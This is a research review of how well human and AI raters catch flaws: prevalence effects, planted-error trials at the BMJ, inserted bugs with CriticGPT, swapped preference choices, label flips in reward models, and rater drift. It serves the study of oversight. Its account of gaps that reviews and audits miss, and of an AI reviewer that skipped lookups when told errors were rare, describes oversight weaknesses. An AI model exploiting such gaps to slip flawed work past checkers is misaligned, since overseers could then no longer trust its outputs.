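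This isn't a fair comparison of the two ways of answering, however, because the researchers corrected only the probability answers. The correction never changes the order of the images, so for a yes-or-no label it has the same effect as lowering the cutoff. In the illustration above, it amounts to flagging every image with an average above 30%. An organiser with yes-or-no answers could also lower the cutoff, for instance by flagging any cell that at least three of the nine raters call a blast, and could use gold items to choose the number. Some of the improvement from 28% to 9% may therefore have been available without the slider. Probabilities did help somewhat before any correction, since the crowd's averages missed fewer blasts than its votes.

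If the organiser uses the same gold items for feedback and measurement, and half of them are blasts, a correction fitted to them will tend to give probabilities that are too high for a stream with 20% blasts. If raters judge each kind of cell the same way in the gold items and the stream, the organiser can fix this by subtracting ln 4, about 1.39, from the corrected log odds. The researchers recommend the simpler option of using two sets of gold items, one for feedback, with whatever mix produces the desired threshold, and one for measurement, with the same mix as the real work.

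### From the labels to a trained classifier

People usually label such images to train a model, so the researchers trained an image classifier on each version of the crowd's labels. They tested each classifier on images left out of training and scored it against the true answers. The classifier trained on yes-or-no labels missed 24% of the blasts, slightly fewer than the 28% the crowd had missed in those labels.

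A classifier can correct for some accidental errors. If raters overlook one blast but recognise several similar ones, the classifier can still learn to identify that kind. It can't do this for a kind of blast that raters usually overlook, because the labels consistently mark such cells as harmless. Most of the bias remained after training. Classifiers trained on labels from groups whose gold items were 20% blasts missed more blasts than those trained on labels from groups with balanced gold items. Within the 20% condition, classifiers trained on labels with both corrections missed the fewest.

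After training on each version of the labels, the classifier gave less accurate probabilities than those it had learned from. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports a related problem in a classifier trained on blood-cell labels that had gone through the same two corrections. That classifier was correct about 94% of the time, but its probabilities were too close to 50% for a model that accurate. An organiser who wants to act on a model's probabilities therefore has to check them again after training.

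### What the extra false alarms cost

The recalibrated crowd labels added few false alarms, but balanced feedback alone added more. For individuals, the table uses the midpoints of the reported ranges. The last row is based on the assumption that balanced feedback left sensitivity unchanged and made the two error rates exactly equal. The agreement figures are estimates for two raters who err independently on equally difficult images.

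| Individual labels | Misses | False alarms | Correct overall | Share flagged | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% blasts in gold items | 37.5% | 12.5% | 82.5% | 22.5% | 73% | 0.23 |
| Same, corrected for each person | 60% | 3% | 86% | 10% | 86% | 0.24 |
| 50% blasts in gold items | 23% | 23% | 77% | 34% | 64% | 0.21 |

With balanced feedback, raters would catch about 29 more blasts and raise about 85 more false alarms in 1,000 images with 200 blasts. That is worthwhile if a miss is more than about three times as bad as a false alarm. In a safety check where a second person looks at every flagged image, a false alarm may waste a minute while a miss may harm a patient, so most organisers would accept the extra false alarms.

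Balanced gold items could make a quality score less accurate. Suppose 20% of a chatbot's answers are really flawed, and the company reports the share that its raters flag. If those raters behave like the ones in the table, the company would report 22.5% when 20% of the gold items are flawed. This is close to the truth only because misses and false alarms nearly cancel out. If the company then switched to balanced gold items, it would report 34%, and the chatbot would seem to have suddenly become much worse.

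A company that knows both error rates can correct the score. If $q$ is the share of items that raters flag, $H$ the detection rate and $FA$ the false alarm rate, the true share of flawed items is

$$\pi = \frac{q - FA}{H - FA}$$

Both the first and last rows then give 20%. The correction needs gold items that are as difficult as the real work, and it recovers only the total, so it can't identify which flagged answers are sound.

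Agreement would be a poor guide to any of these choices. Raw agreement is highest for the labels that miss 60% of the blasts and lowest for those that miss 23%. Kappa barely differs between them.

### From blood cells to long AI responses

No published experiment seems to vary the share of flawed AI responses and measure what raters miss. The closest study of AI outputs may be *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), in which people checked the recorded steps of an AI system that operates a computer and missed small but consequential errors. A new display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. The researchers varied the display, not how often the system went wrong. *Hacking The Human* is closer in another respect, because it studied the prevalence effect with emails instead of pictures.

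A rater can take in an image of a blood cell at a glance and answer yes or no, but a chatbot's answer may contain twenty claims, and the rater decides how many to check. Wolfe notes that people searching for rare targets also give up sooner. A rater who has found nothing wrong in fifty answers may stop opening the cited sources, and would then have no evidence about whether a citation is false. That would reduce the rater's sensitivity, and recalibration couldn't restore it because recalibration only moves the threshold.

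Flaws in AI responses also come in many kinds, each much rarer than flaws in general. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Balanced gold items might therefore do little to help raters catch a kind of flaw that the gold items don't include. If half of the gold items contain a wrong date, for example, raters will learn to expect wrong dates.

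But looking something up may protect raters from the effect. A rater who compares a dosage with an official table will see a mismatch however rare such errors are. Requiring the lookup might therefore matter more than the mix of gold items. Researchers could test both by randomly assigning raters to two groups that review the same chatbot answers, mixed with gold answers of which either 5% or 50% contain a false claim. Half of each group would have to open every source. Researchers would need to record which sources the other raters opened, to see whether those raters had stopped checking or had only become more reluctant to object.

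## Planted-flaw tests: inserted bugs and swapped choices

A planted-flaw test measures how many deliberately inserted errors raters catch. In two large tests at a medical journal, reviewers caught only a quarter to a third of the planted errors, and training them made little lasting difference. The method measures detection clearly, but natural flaws may be easier or harder to notice than planted ones, so the results don't always carry over to ordinary work.

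### How the method works

The researcher takes outputs that seem sound, alters some of them and records every change. Raters then review the outputs under the normal protocol, and the researcher counts the changes they report. This is a good way to compare protocols, because two randomly assigned groups of raters can review the same flaws.

The researcher can measure false alarms by showing other raters the unaltered version. If 60% of raters object to the altered sentence and 15% object to the original, the detection rate for that sentence is 60% and the false alarm rate is 15%.

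Organisers can also use the detection rate to estimate how many natural flaws remain. If raters catch a share $h$ of the planted flaws and also find $n$ natural ones, which an expert confirms, the estimated total of natural flaws is

$$N = \frac{n}{h}$$

Suppose the company plants 50 false claims in its chatbot's medical answers. Raters catch 30 of them, or 60%, and also find 24 natural false claims. If raters catch natural false claims at the same rate, there are an estimated 40 in total, and 16 remain undetected. But if natural false claims are harder to spot and raters catch only 30%, there are really 80, and 56 remain. With only 50 planted claims, the true detection rate for planted claims is also uncertain and could be anywhere from about 46% to 72%.

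Planted flaws can be too easy to find because an edit often leaves traces. Someone who changes a total but not the figures above it creates a contradiction that a rater can notice without opening a source. Planted flaws can also be too hard to find if the person inserting them tries to fool the raters. They may also be so frequent that raters come to expect them, and raters who expect flaws tend to catch a larger share of them. An organiser can avoid that by planting only a few flaws in ordinary work, but collecting enough cases then takes longer.

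### Planted errors in scientific papers

Medical journals used this method long before AI developers did. In *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, Godlee et al. (1998) ran a randomised trial at the BMJ, a British medical journal. They put eight weaknesses into a paper the journal had accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses. Smith (1997), the journal's editor, reports in the editorial *Peer review* that no reviewer found more than five and 16% found none.

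Godlee et al. hid the authors' names from some reviewers and asked some to sign their reports, but did not test training. Neither change made a significant difference. A group that didn't know it was in a study also showed no significant difference, which is some reassurance that knowing about a test doesn't change reviewers' behavior very much.

A later trial, reported in Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, did test training. It randomly assigned 607 BMJ reviewers to face-to-face training, a self-taught package or no training. During the trial, each reviewer received the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. The group figures in the table come from an earlier report on the same trial, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), *Effects of training on quality of peer review*.

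| Major errors found, out of nine | First paper, before training | Second paper, after training | Third paper, six months after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reviewers | 2.58 | 2.71 | 3.0 |
| The two trained groups | about average | 3.14 and 2.96 | no clear benefit |
| Untrained group | about average | 2.13 | |

After training, reviewers found almost one more error than the untrained group, which raised the detection rate from 24% to about 34%. Six months later, the researchers no longer found a benefit. The untrained group found fewer errors in the second paper than reviewers had found in the first, perhaps because the second paper's errors were harder to find. Without that group for comparison, training would have appeared to add only about half an error.

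Some of the benefit may have come from trained reviewers being more willing to criticise. In the two trained groups, 92% and 84% of reviewers recommended rejecting the second paper, compared with 76% of untrained reviewers. Rejection is sensible for a paper with nine major errors, but all three papers contained planted errors, so the trial can't show whether trained reviewers would also reject sound papers more often.

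Haste alone doesn't explain the low rates. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a review of such trials, reports that reviewers spent an average of 117 minutes per paper with training and 109 without. Reviewers may have noticed some errors without listing them, for instance because one fatal problem seemed enough, but those who recommended rejection reported more errors than the others. Schroter and colleagues found that reviewers did especially badly on errors about the study's context, which may take outside knowledge to recognise.

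Three independent reviewers who each caught 29% of the errors would together catch 64% if every error were equally hard to spot. The real figure is probably lower, because some errors were much easier to spot than others. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection noticed the most conspicuous error, a biased method of assigning patients to treatments.

Other trials also suggest that short training does little. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research, concluded from ten studies that training reviewers may slightly improve error detection. Many reviewers drop out of these trials, which would bias the comparison if the least interested people left some groups more than others. In the trial by Schroter and colleagues, for example, between 418 and 522 of the reviewers examined each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*.

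### Inserted bugs in code

For OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into Python code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors described each bug as if they had found it during a code review, which gave the researchers a precise answer key. The contractors also had to check that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, although the researchers didn't strictly enforce this.

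Contractors from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT then reviewed the code. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and consult manuals, and took a median of about 50 minutes per task. CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had trained to find problems, also wrote reviews. In a third arrangement, contractors started with CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit, delete or add to.

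Other contractors scored the reviews, comparing four at a time without knowing who had written them. They knew what the bug was and judged whether each review mentioned it. They also checked the reviews for made-up bugs and nitpicks.

| Who wrote the review | Real bugs caught | Invented bugs and nitpicks |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor alone | Fewest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | Substantially more | Most |
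| Contractor with CriticGPT | About as many as CriticGPT alone | In between |

McAleese and colleagues think that contractors missed bugs mainly because they made fewer comments. They also cite gaps in knowledge, such as unfamiliar Python libraries, and the difficulty of some bugs. If they are right about the comments, the protocol partly explains the missed bugs, and contractors might have caught more if asked to list more possible problems. They would probably also have reported more bugs that weren't there.

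Contractors got credit for finding a bug if they left CriticGPT's comment about it in place, so the third row doesn't show that the tool made people better at finding bugs. Translators got credit in much the same way when a tool had already highlighted the errors. The contractors contributed most clearly by deleting false comments, and they removed suggestions more often than they added them.

Knowing about a planted bug also made the people scoring the reviews agree more than they did when comparing reviews of unaltered code, where nobody had told them what to look for. Critics that McAleese and colleagues trained only on the unaltered-code comparisons performed much worse, and the researchers suspect that the lower agreement was the cause. Higher agreement probably did reflect better ratings here, because the people scoring knew about a real flaw in advance.

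### Catching more and inventing more

A critic that makes more comments is more likely to mention the real bug, and also more likely to invent one. McAleese and colleagues controlled this trade-off by generating 28 candidate reviews of each program and choosing the one with the highest value of

$$r + \lambda n$$

where $r$ is a reward model's score for the review, $n$ is the number of passages it criticises and $\lambda$ sets how much to favour longer reviews. A larger $\lambda$ gives more complete reviews with more false claims. The researchers don't know which setting would produce the best training data, since finding out would mean collecting a separate set of ratings for each one.

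How many comments a critic should make depends on how common bugs are, which a planted-flaw test can obscure. Suppose 100 programs each contain one bug. A critic that makes two comments on each program catches 60 bugs, and one that makes four catches 75. If a person needs two minutes to check a comment, the extra 200 comments take about 27 minutes of checking per additional bug, which is short compared with a 50-minute review. But if only 5 of the 100 programs contain a bug, the same 200 comments catch fewer than one additional bug on average, and the checking time rises to almost nine hours per bug.

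*Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports that curl, a widely used data-transfer program, closed its reward scheme for security bug reports after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. In the paper's own tests, more than 80 AI agents, including some assigned to find objections, unanimously endorsed a nonexistent vulnerability, which a single practical test of the software disproved.

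### Planted bugs and natural ones

McAleese and colleagues also used natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made. People preferred AI-written reviews to human ones more than 80% of the time for planted bugs, but 63% of the time for natural ones. This is partly because a natural bug entered the set only if a rater had already noticed it, which favoured human reviewers, and because the planted bugs were harder for people and more severe on average. Neither set represents the natural bugs that nobody notices, which matter most to an organiser.

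CriticGPT had an advantage on planted bugs because most of its training examples contained them, but contractors had chosen bugs that an AI critic sometimes missed. ChatGPT, which didn't have that training, also caught substantially more planted bugs than the contractors did, so the training can't explain all of CriticGPT's lead over them.

To look for flaws that people had missed in ordinary data, the researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training examples that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which didn't involve code. When it reported a problem, a second rater reviewed the example with the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second raters working without critiques gave a similarly poor rating to 6% of "flawless" examples. The difference doesn't isolate the benefit of reading a critique, because the 24% covers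 only examples that CriticGPT had flagged, which were probably worse to begin with. Some raters may also have accepted incorrect critiques.

Later work on code is less encouraging about such help. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes an experiment in which 29 developers carried out 72 reviews of Python and Java projects with planted problems. Developers who received a ChatGPT review considered most of its points valid, but the only significant gain was in finding low-severity problems. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) appears to summarise the same experiment, reporting that AI reviews redirected developers' attention but did not help them find serious problems, save time or feel more confident. The experiment was small, so it could have missed a moderate benefit.

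The result may also depend on the material. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), which presents datasets of annotated errors for this kind of research, cites an earlier experiment with summaries in which people who saw AI-written critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who did not. A critique can direct people to a serious flaw only if it mentions one, so the benefit should vary with the critic and the task.

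For AI reviewers working alone, the gap between artificial and real code can be enormous. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) tested five models with an F1 score, which combines the share of bugs found ($R$) with the share of reported bugs that are real ($P$):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The score was 0.847 on synthetic examples and 0.066 on real code changes. On the real changes, at least one of the two shares was 6.6% or lower. If the answer key left out real bugs, correct reports of them would count as false, which could explain some of the drop. Even so, a developer who relied only on the synthetic examples would badly overestimate how useful these reviewers are.

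### An AI reviewer with false expectations

Planted errors let a researcher control how often flaws occur and what the checker believes about them. In *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), an AI reviewer checked short financial briefs with nine figures each and could look up each figure in company filings. Its instructions were to count each lookup as a loss of 3 minutes and each missed error as a loss of 10 hours.

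In one comparison, 12 of 40 briefs contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate of 30%, it corrected all 12. When he told it the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 briefs and left 9 of the wrong figures in place, so 22.5% of the briefs still contained an error. The reviewer was following its instructions sensibly, since at a 3% error rate a full check would take 27 minutes and prevent an expected loss of only 18. Adding an instruction to treat the 3% figure as unverified hardly helped.

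Across several such tests, the reviewer caught 89% of the wrong figures copied from another company in the same brief, which made the same figure appear twice, but only 44% to 67% of other kinds. Lijo had also planned to compare planted errors with natural ones, but the AI model that drafted the briefs made no errors of its own in 140 briefs. The study tested one reviewing model and no human reviewers.

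### Choices that raters didn't make

A researcher can also plant an error in the record of a rater's choice. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, recruited 50 people on Prolific to compare 20 pairs of chatbot responses each. After some choices, Wu showed them only the chosen response on a new page and asked them to justify choosing it. For four pairs per person, the page instead showed the rejected response under a heading that presented it as their choice.

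People objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unnoticed or at least unreported. Psychologists call the failure to notice such swaps choice blindness. In the original experiment, people chose between photographs of faces and noticed 13% of the swaps at the time.

The result suggests that asking for a justification is a poor way to catch mistakes in recorded labels. If a software fault saves "B" when the rater clicks "A", asking the rater "Why did you choose B?" will seldom reveal the error. Wu cites a real fault of this kind, a scoring bug in the widely used preference dataset UltraFeedback. Correcting the scores changed the preferred response in almost half of the examples, and people discovered the bug only by inspecting the data months after its release.

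Wu's experiment does not measure whether raters see flaws in responses, because nobody asked them to look for errors and they made their original choices with both responses in view. It is also not evidence that 91% of preference labels are wrong, since the recorded choice is still correct unless something changes it.

What people wrote is more informative than the headline figure.

| Justification | Share of the 200 swaps |
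|---|---|
| Objects that this wasn't the chosen response | 9.0% |
| Describes the response the person really chose | 34.5% |
| Describes the swapped response | 21.0% |
| Is too vague to match with either | 35.5% |

Comparing each justification with the recorded choice could therefore have raised suspicion in up to 43.5% of cases. This would take much more work than collecting the text, and it would also produce false alarms when an ordinary justification seemed to describe the wrong response. How often that would happen is unknown, because Wu classified only the justifications for swapped choices.

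The third row shows why a plausible explanation isn't proof of careful checking. One participant rejected a response that wrongly described Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the Moon and the Sun. When the page then presented that response as the participant's own choice, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

Several features of the study may have raised the share of unnoticed swaps. The participants' choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so many pairs were probably hard to tell apart. Professional platforms often keep both responses on screen, which would make a swap easier to spot. Some participants may also have noticed swaps but said nothing at the time, as nine who never objected during the task described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards.

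The sample is small too. Wu gives a 95% confidence interval of 86% to 94%, which is probably too narrow because it treats the 200 swaps as independent, when all 18 objections came from 11 people. AI raters also classified the justifications, though Wu says people checked the results of the first round.

### Why a standard audit would miss flipped labels

Wu then tested how much wrong labels damage a reward model. He took about 161,000 pairs from a public preference dataset, flipped a random share of the labels and trained reward models on the result. Audits typically check accuracy, meaning how often the model scores the preferred response higher on pairs it hasn't seen. For the smaller of two models, accuracy fell very little until half the labels were wrong.

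| Training labels flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in accuracy, in percentage points | 0.9 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 17.4 |

The reward margin, the average difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses, shrank much faster. It halved when about 16% of the labels were flipped in the smaller model and about 33% in the larger one, which has 2 billion parameters.

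A simple calculation shows why accuracy can survive while the margin shrinks. Suppose a share $q$ of raters prefers response A, and a random share $f$ of the labels is then flipped. The share of labels favouring A becomes $q'$, where

$$q' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2f)\left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

As long as $f$ is below one half, a response that most raters prefer still gets most of the labels. If 80% prefer A, flipping 10% of the labels leaves A with 74%. A reward model that learns these shares perfectly still ranks A first, but its margin, $\ln\big(q'/(1-q')\big)$, falls by a quarter, from 1.39 to 1.05. Flipping 22% would halve the original margin. Real models also learn from limited data, so their accuracy falls somewhat as the labels get noisier.

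A fall of 0.9 points could be mistaken for ordinary variation between training runs. An organiser wouldn't see the fall anyway, because they would have no clean labels for comparison, and the pairs in the accuracy test would usually come from the same faulty process. In Wu's experiment, the smaller model's accuracy was about 67% with the original labels. If 10% of both the training and the test labels were wrong, the organiser would measure about 63%, which could also be explained by people disagreeing about which responses are better.

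Statistical tests can detect flips at the 10% level, but Wu's most sensitive one requires several models trained on known clean labels. The reward model's own scores don't reveal the flips. When Wu used a model trained on 50% flipped labels to choose the best of up to 64 responses, its choices were no better than random, yet its scores for them rose with the number of responses.

Random flips are also a mild error because they tend to cancel out. When Wu flipped the labels of the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the reward signal almost disappeared, but flipping the 30% with the largest margins left it largely intact. He argues that raters are more likely to miss swaps on close pairs, but his evidence comes from AI raters.

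Gold pairs offer an easier way to find faults in the recording process. An organiser could pair a correct answer with a copy that contains an obvious planted error, then check which one the system recorded as preferred. If raters choose correctly 98% of the time, 200 such pairs should produce about 4 wrong labels. If the software also flips 10% of all labels, about 23 should be wrong.

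## Annotation logs: fatigue, practice and drift

Work logs can show that raters' behaviour changed during a project, but they usually can't show why it changed or whether raters missed more flaws. In one 2026 study, agreement fell sharply over ten weeks. In another, raters who unknowingly judged the same items twice showed no clear drift within a batch.

### What a log can show

Time stamps show how long raters spend on each item and when they take breaks. The sequence of labels shows whether a rater has started repeating the same answer. An organiser can also include hidden repeats, items that reappear later without the rater being told, to see how often raters change their answers.

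Suppose raters catch 60% of the flaws in their first 100 items and 40% in later ones. They may have become tired, or the later items may have been harder. The rate can also fall without any rater getting worse. If half of the raters always catch 80% of flaws, the other half always catch 40%, and the better half quit after 100 items, the average falls from 60% to 40%. A steady rate doesn't rule out fatigue either, because practice may have offset it.

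Showing each rater the items in a different random order rules out harder items as the explanation for a change over time, and comparing raters only with their own earlier work rules out dropouts. Separating fatigue from learning is harder, but breaks can help, since a rater should recover from fatigue during a break and keep most of what they learned. Ideally, the organiser assigns the breaks at random, because raters who choose their own may stop when the work is going badly.

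### Ten weeks of labelling tweets

For *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three native speakers of Setswana, a language of South Africa and Botswana, label 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. The annotators, all students, did a training round and then seven batches of 500. Randolph's kappa was 0.76 overall, but it fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.82 in the fourth, 0.64 in the fifth and 0.60 in the seventh.

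The decline is even steeper with a different correction for chance. The students rarely used two of the five labels, which inflates Randolph's kappa. With five labels, the first and last kappas correspond to raw agreement of about 94% and 68%. If chance agreement is instead calculated from the final shares of the three main labels, and those shares were similar in every batch, kappa falls from about 0.90 to 0.48.

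The students also got faster, with the median time between labels falling from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 by the sixth batch. Most of this speed-up came between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable, and the students spent about as long on tweets they agreed on as on those they didn't. That looks more like practice than carelessness. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018) likewise reports that labelling times dropped over roughly the first 25 tweets. Speed is a better warning sign for long texts, because someone who approves a 400-word chatbot answer after ten seconds can't have read it.

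Abdulmumin and colleagues doubt that harder tweets caused the decline, because agreement barely varied with a tweet's length or with how confidently software identified it as Setswana. But neither measure captures irony, which they think is one reason the students often disagreed about whether a tweet was negative or neutral. They expect that relabelling the same tweets on a better schedule would produce much higher agreement, but they have not tested this.

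### Runs of identical labels

Runs of identical labels averaged 1.4 or 1.5 labels in training and between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. The increase was clearest for two of the three students, and agreement fell most sharply in the batch where their runs grew most. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret the long runs as a sign that the students were labelling without paying full attention. Survey researchers call this straightlining, and Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, notes that it has been little studied in annotation research.

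These runs are still short, though. If labels come in random order and $p_k$ is the share of items with label $k$, the average run length is

$$\frac{1}{1 - \sum_k p_k^2}$$

In the final dataset, 15% of tweets are positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, so the expected average run of identical labels is about 1.6 tweets. Runs of five or more, which the researchers treat as a sign of careless labelling, would occur about eight times in every 500 tweets by chance. A batch with 10% positive, 30% negative and 60% neutral tweets would have an average run of 1.85 even if the students read every tweet carefully.

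The longer runs could mean that the students stopped reading closely, or that later batches contained more tweets of one kind. An organiser can learn more by shuffling each rater's labels into random order and measuring the runs that result. If the real runs are much longer than the shuffled ones, the rater gave the same label in clusters.

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest an alert when the average run of identical labels exceeds 1.8. That threshold wouldn't work for rare flaws. If 5% of a chatbot's answers are flawed, even a rater who flags exactly those answers will have an average run of 10.5.

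### Labelling at the same time

The strongest predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students had labelled a tweet.

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Randolph's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend that raters finish each batch within a short period, such as 48 hours, or label the same items together in live sessions. But the gaps grew during the project, from an average of less than a day in the first two batches to more than 20 days in the seventh, which ran into the end of the semester. Anything else that lowered agreement in later batches would therefore make long gaps look harmful. Comparing short and long gaps within the same batch would be a fairer test.

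The pattern also doesn't look like a gradual change in mood or standards, because agreement is much lower once the gap exceeds a minute but no lower for gaps of several hours than for gaps of several minutes. Three people working separately would rarely reach the same tweet within a minute of each other, yet this happened for a quarter of the dataset, so the students may have been working side by side. The paper describes their labels as independent, and the software hid each student's labels from the others, but students in the same room could still have talked. If they did, the kappa of 0.98 partly reflects their discussion.

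Working at the same time could raise agreement without making the labels more accurate, even if the students don't talk to each other. If a news story makes all three stricter on Tuesday, they will still agree about Tuesday's tweets, and nobody will notice that Monday's standard was different.

### What hidden repeats found

Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, tested for drift more directly. Two of the researchers labelled 1,000 uses of "rather than" in research papers as annoying, legitimate or unsure. In each of two batches, 40 early items reappeared later without being marked as repeats. One researcher gave the same label to 61 of the 80 repeats (76%), and the other to 67 (84%). Of the 32 changes, 22 were between "legitimate" and "unsure".

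Drift should move most of the changed labels in the same direction, whereas inconsistency should move about as many each way. When the first researcher labelled uses a second time, three labels changed to annoying and four changed from annoying to not annoying. For the second researcher, two changed to annoying and none changed the other way. This is no evidence of drift, but the test is weak because both researchers found few uses annoying. Even if all the changes were in the same direction, at least six would be needed to reach the 5% level with the usual significance test.

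The share of all items labelled annoying is more informative. The first researcher's rate was flat after the first fifth of the work, and the second's was flat within each batch. The second researcher's rate for 2026 papers rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between the batches, which they labelled on different days. That difference is only slightly larger than chance would usually produce. The team had analysed the first batch in the meantime, which may have changed what the second researcher noticed.

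In a later set of uses from 2026 papers, the first researcher's rate rose from 11.5% to 17.9%, while the second's fell to 5.0%. The first researcher had reported becoming more sensitive to the phrase. In this study, people's standards seem to have changed more between sessions than within them.

Raters who each label consistently may still apply different standards. The two researchers gave the same label to 73.6% of items, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.18. One found 91 uses annoying and the other found 66, but they agreed on only 19 of these.

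### Position in the task and neighbouring items

Beck and several co-authors have studied order effects in labelling hateful and offensive tweets. Beck's dissertation summarises one experiment in which people became significantly less likely to call a tweet hateful or offensive as the task went on, although the effect was small.

*Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger experiment, which randomly assigned 917 people to five screen layouts. In two of them, people checked up to 50 tweets for either offensive language or hate speech, then checked the same tweets for the other. They called 59.0% of tweets offensive when that question came first and 54.4% when it came second. For hate speech, the figures were 33.5% and 31.8%. Kern and colleagues suggest that fatigue may have lowered the quality of the second round. But ordinary rudeness may also seem milder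 to people who have just been looking for hate speech.

The tweets seen just before can have a much larger effect. *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (Eckman, Beck and colleagues, 2022) reports preliminary results in which people labelled the same middling tweets as hate speech 51% of the time after seeing less hateful ones, but 33% of the time after seeing more hateful ones. Similarly, a rater quoted in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that they tended to score texts as less subjective after several highly subjective ones in a row. When people get feedback, as in the blood-cell experiments, frequent targets instead make them more willing to report one.

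Such a shift may barely show up in agreement rates. If the middling tweets were all alike and people judged them independently, two people who saw them in the same order would agree on 50% or 56% of them, depending on the order, and two people who saw them in different orders would agree on 50%.

### Effects of screen layout

In the other three layouts in the experiment by Kern and colleagues, annotators judged both qualities of a tweet before moving to the next one. The table shows the share of tweets that annotators gave each label, and a tweet could have both.

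| Layout | Offensive | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both options on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Separate screens, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Separate screens, offensive first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

People gave both labels least often when the options shared a screen, perhaps because they could tick one and move on. Kern and colleagues suspect this layout is the most common in practice, since it takes the fewest clicks. Without an answer key, we can't tell whether the extra labels in the other layouts were correct.

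Layout can also reward people for overlooking something. In an earlier experiment by the same group, reported in *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights* (2022), people who saw the hate speech question first called 46.6% of tweets hate speech and another 35.4% offensive, a total of 82%. People who saw the offensive question first called 39.3% hate speech and another 33.8% offensive, a total of 73%. Slides by Eckman and colleagues, which appear to describe the same experiment, show that the second group got the hate speech question only if they had called the tweet offensive. Answering "no" therefore saved them a question, which may be why they gave fewer tweets either label.

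The same could happen when raters check AI outputs. In an experiment in Beck's dissertation, people reviewed labels they believed came from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a label if reporting an error meant they also had to supply the right value. A form that opens whenever a rater flags an answer gives the rater a similar reason to accept it.

### How tired raters can agree more

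If tired raters all fall back on the most common label, they may agree more often while missing more flaws. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's answers are flawed, and an alert rater catches 70% of the flaws and wrongly flags 5% of the sound answers. A tired rater passes some answers without reading them. The table assumes that two tired raters do this equally often, at random and independently of each other.

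| Answers passed unread | Detection rate | Raw agreement | Randolph's kappa | Cohen's kappa | Average run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 87% | 0.75 | 0.37 | 4.9 |
| Half | 35% | 91% | 0.82 | 0.18 | 9.2 |
| 90% | 7% | 98% | 0.96 | 0.03 | 44 |

As raters stop reading, raw agreement and Randolph's kappa rise, Cohen's kappa falls, and runs of identical labels get longer. An organiser who tracked Cohen's kappa and run length would notice a change. But a stream with fewer flaws would affect both measures in the same way, so neither is proof of fatigue.

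The three students' raw agreement fell over the project, so they can't all have defaulted to the same label. If fatigue caused the drop, one of them may have stayed attentive while the others didn't, or they may have defaulted to different labels.

No published study appears to have measured both agreement and misses as raters of AI outputs grew tired. Vigilance research measures how detection changes over time, but usually with simple signals. In the hate speech experiments, raters applied fewer labels later in the task, which fits the prediction, but there was no answer key to show whether they were missing cases they should have labeled.

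### Session length, item order and repeats

None of these studies supports a particular limit on session length. In the hate speech experiments, people made up to 100 judgments about short tweets, and position had modest effects. The much larger decline in the Setswana project happened over weeks, alongside deadlines and long breaks. A limit for chatbot answers should probably be in minutes, since rating one answer can take as long as rating dozens of tweets. In very short projects, raters may leave just as they become skilled. The fact-checkers in the Google DeepMind study were more accurate in later rounds. An organiser could randomly assign raters to sessions of 30 or 90 minutes and compare how many known flaws they catch near the end.

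The case for giving each rater a different random order is stronger. If all raters share an order, any bias it creates shifts their labels for an item in the same direction. Different orders let some of that bias average out, though they may lower agreement slightly. Saving each rater's order lets researchers check whether the preceding items influenced a label.

Hidden repeats should appear on different days as well as within a session, because Zamaraeva and colleagues saw the largest changes between sessions. The repeats should also include enough items with the rare label; otherwise, they will mostly measure raters' consistency on easy passes.

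To find out whether raters miss more flaws as they work, the organiser also needs known flaws at random points in the sequence. If the share of flaws caught fell from 70% to 50%, detecting the drop with reasonable confidence would take about 90 chances to catch a flaw early in the session and 90 late in it. Ten raters could provide that if each saw nine flaws early and nine late.
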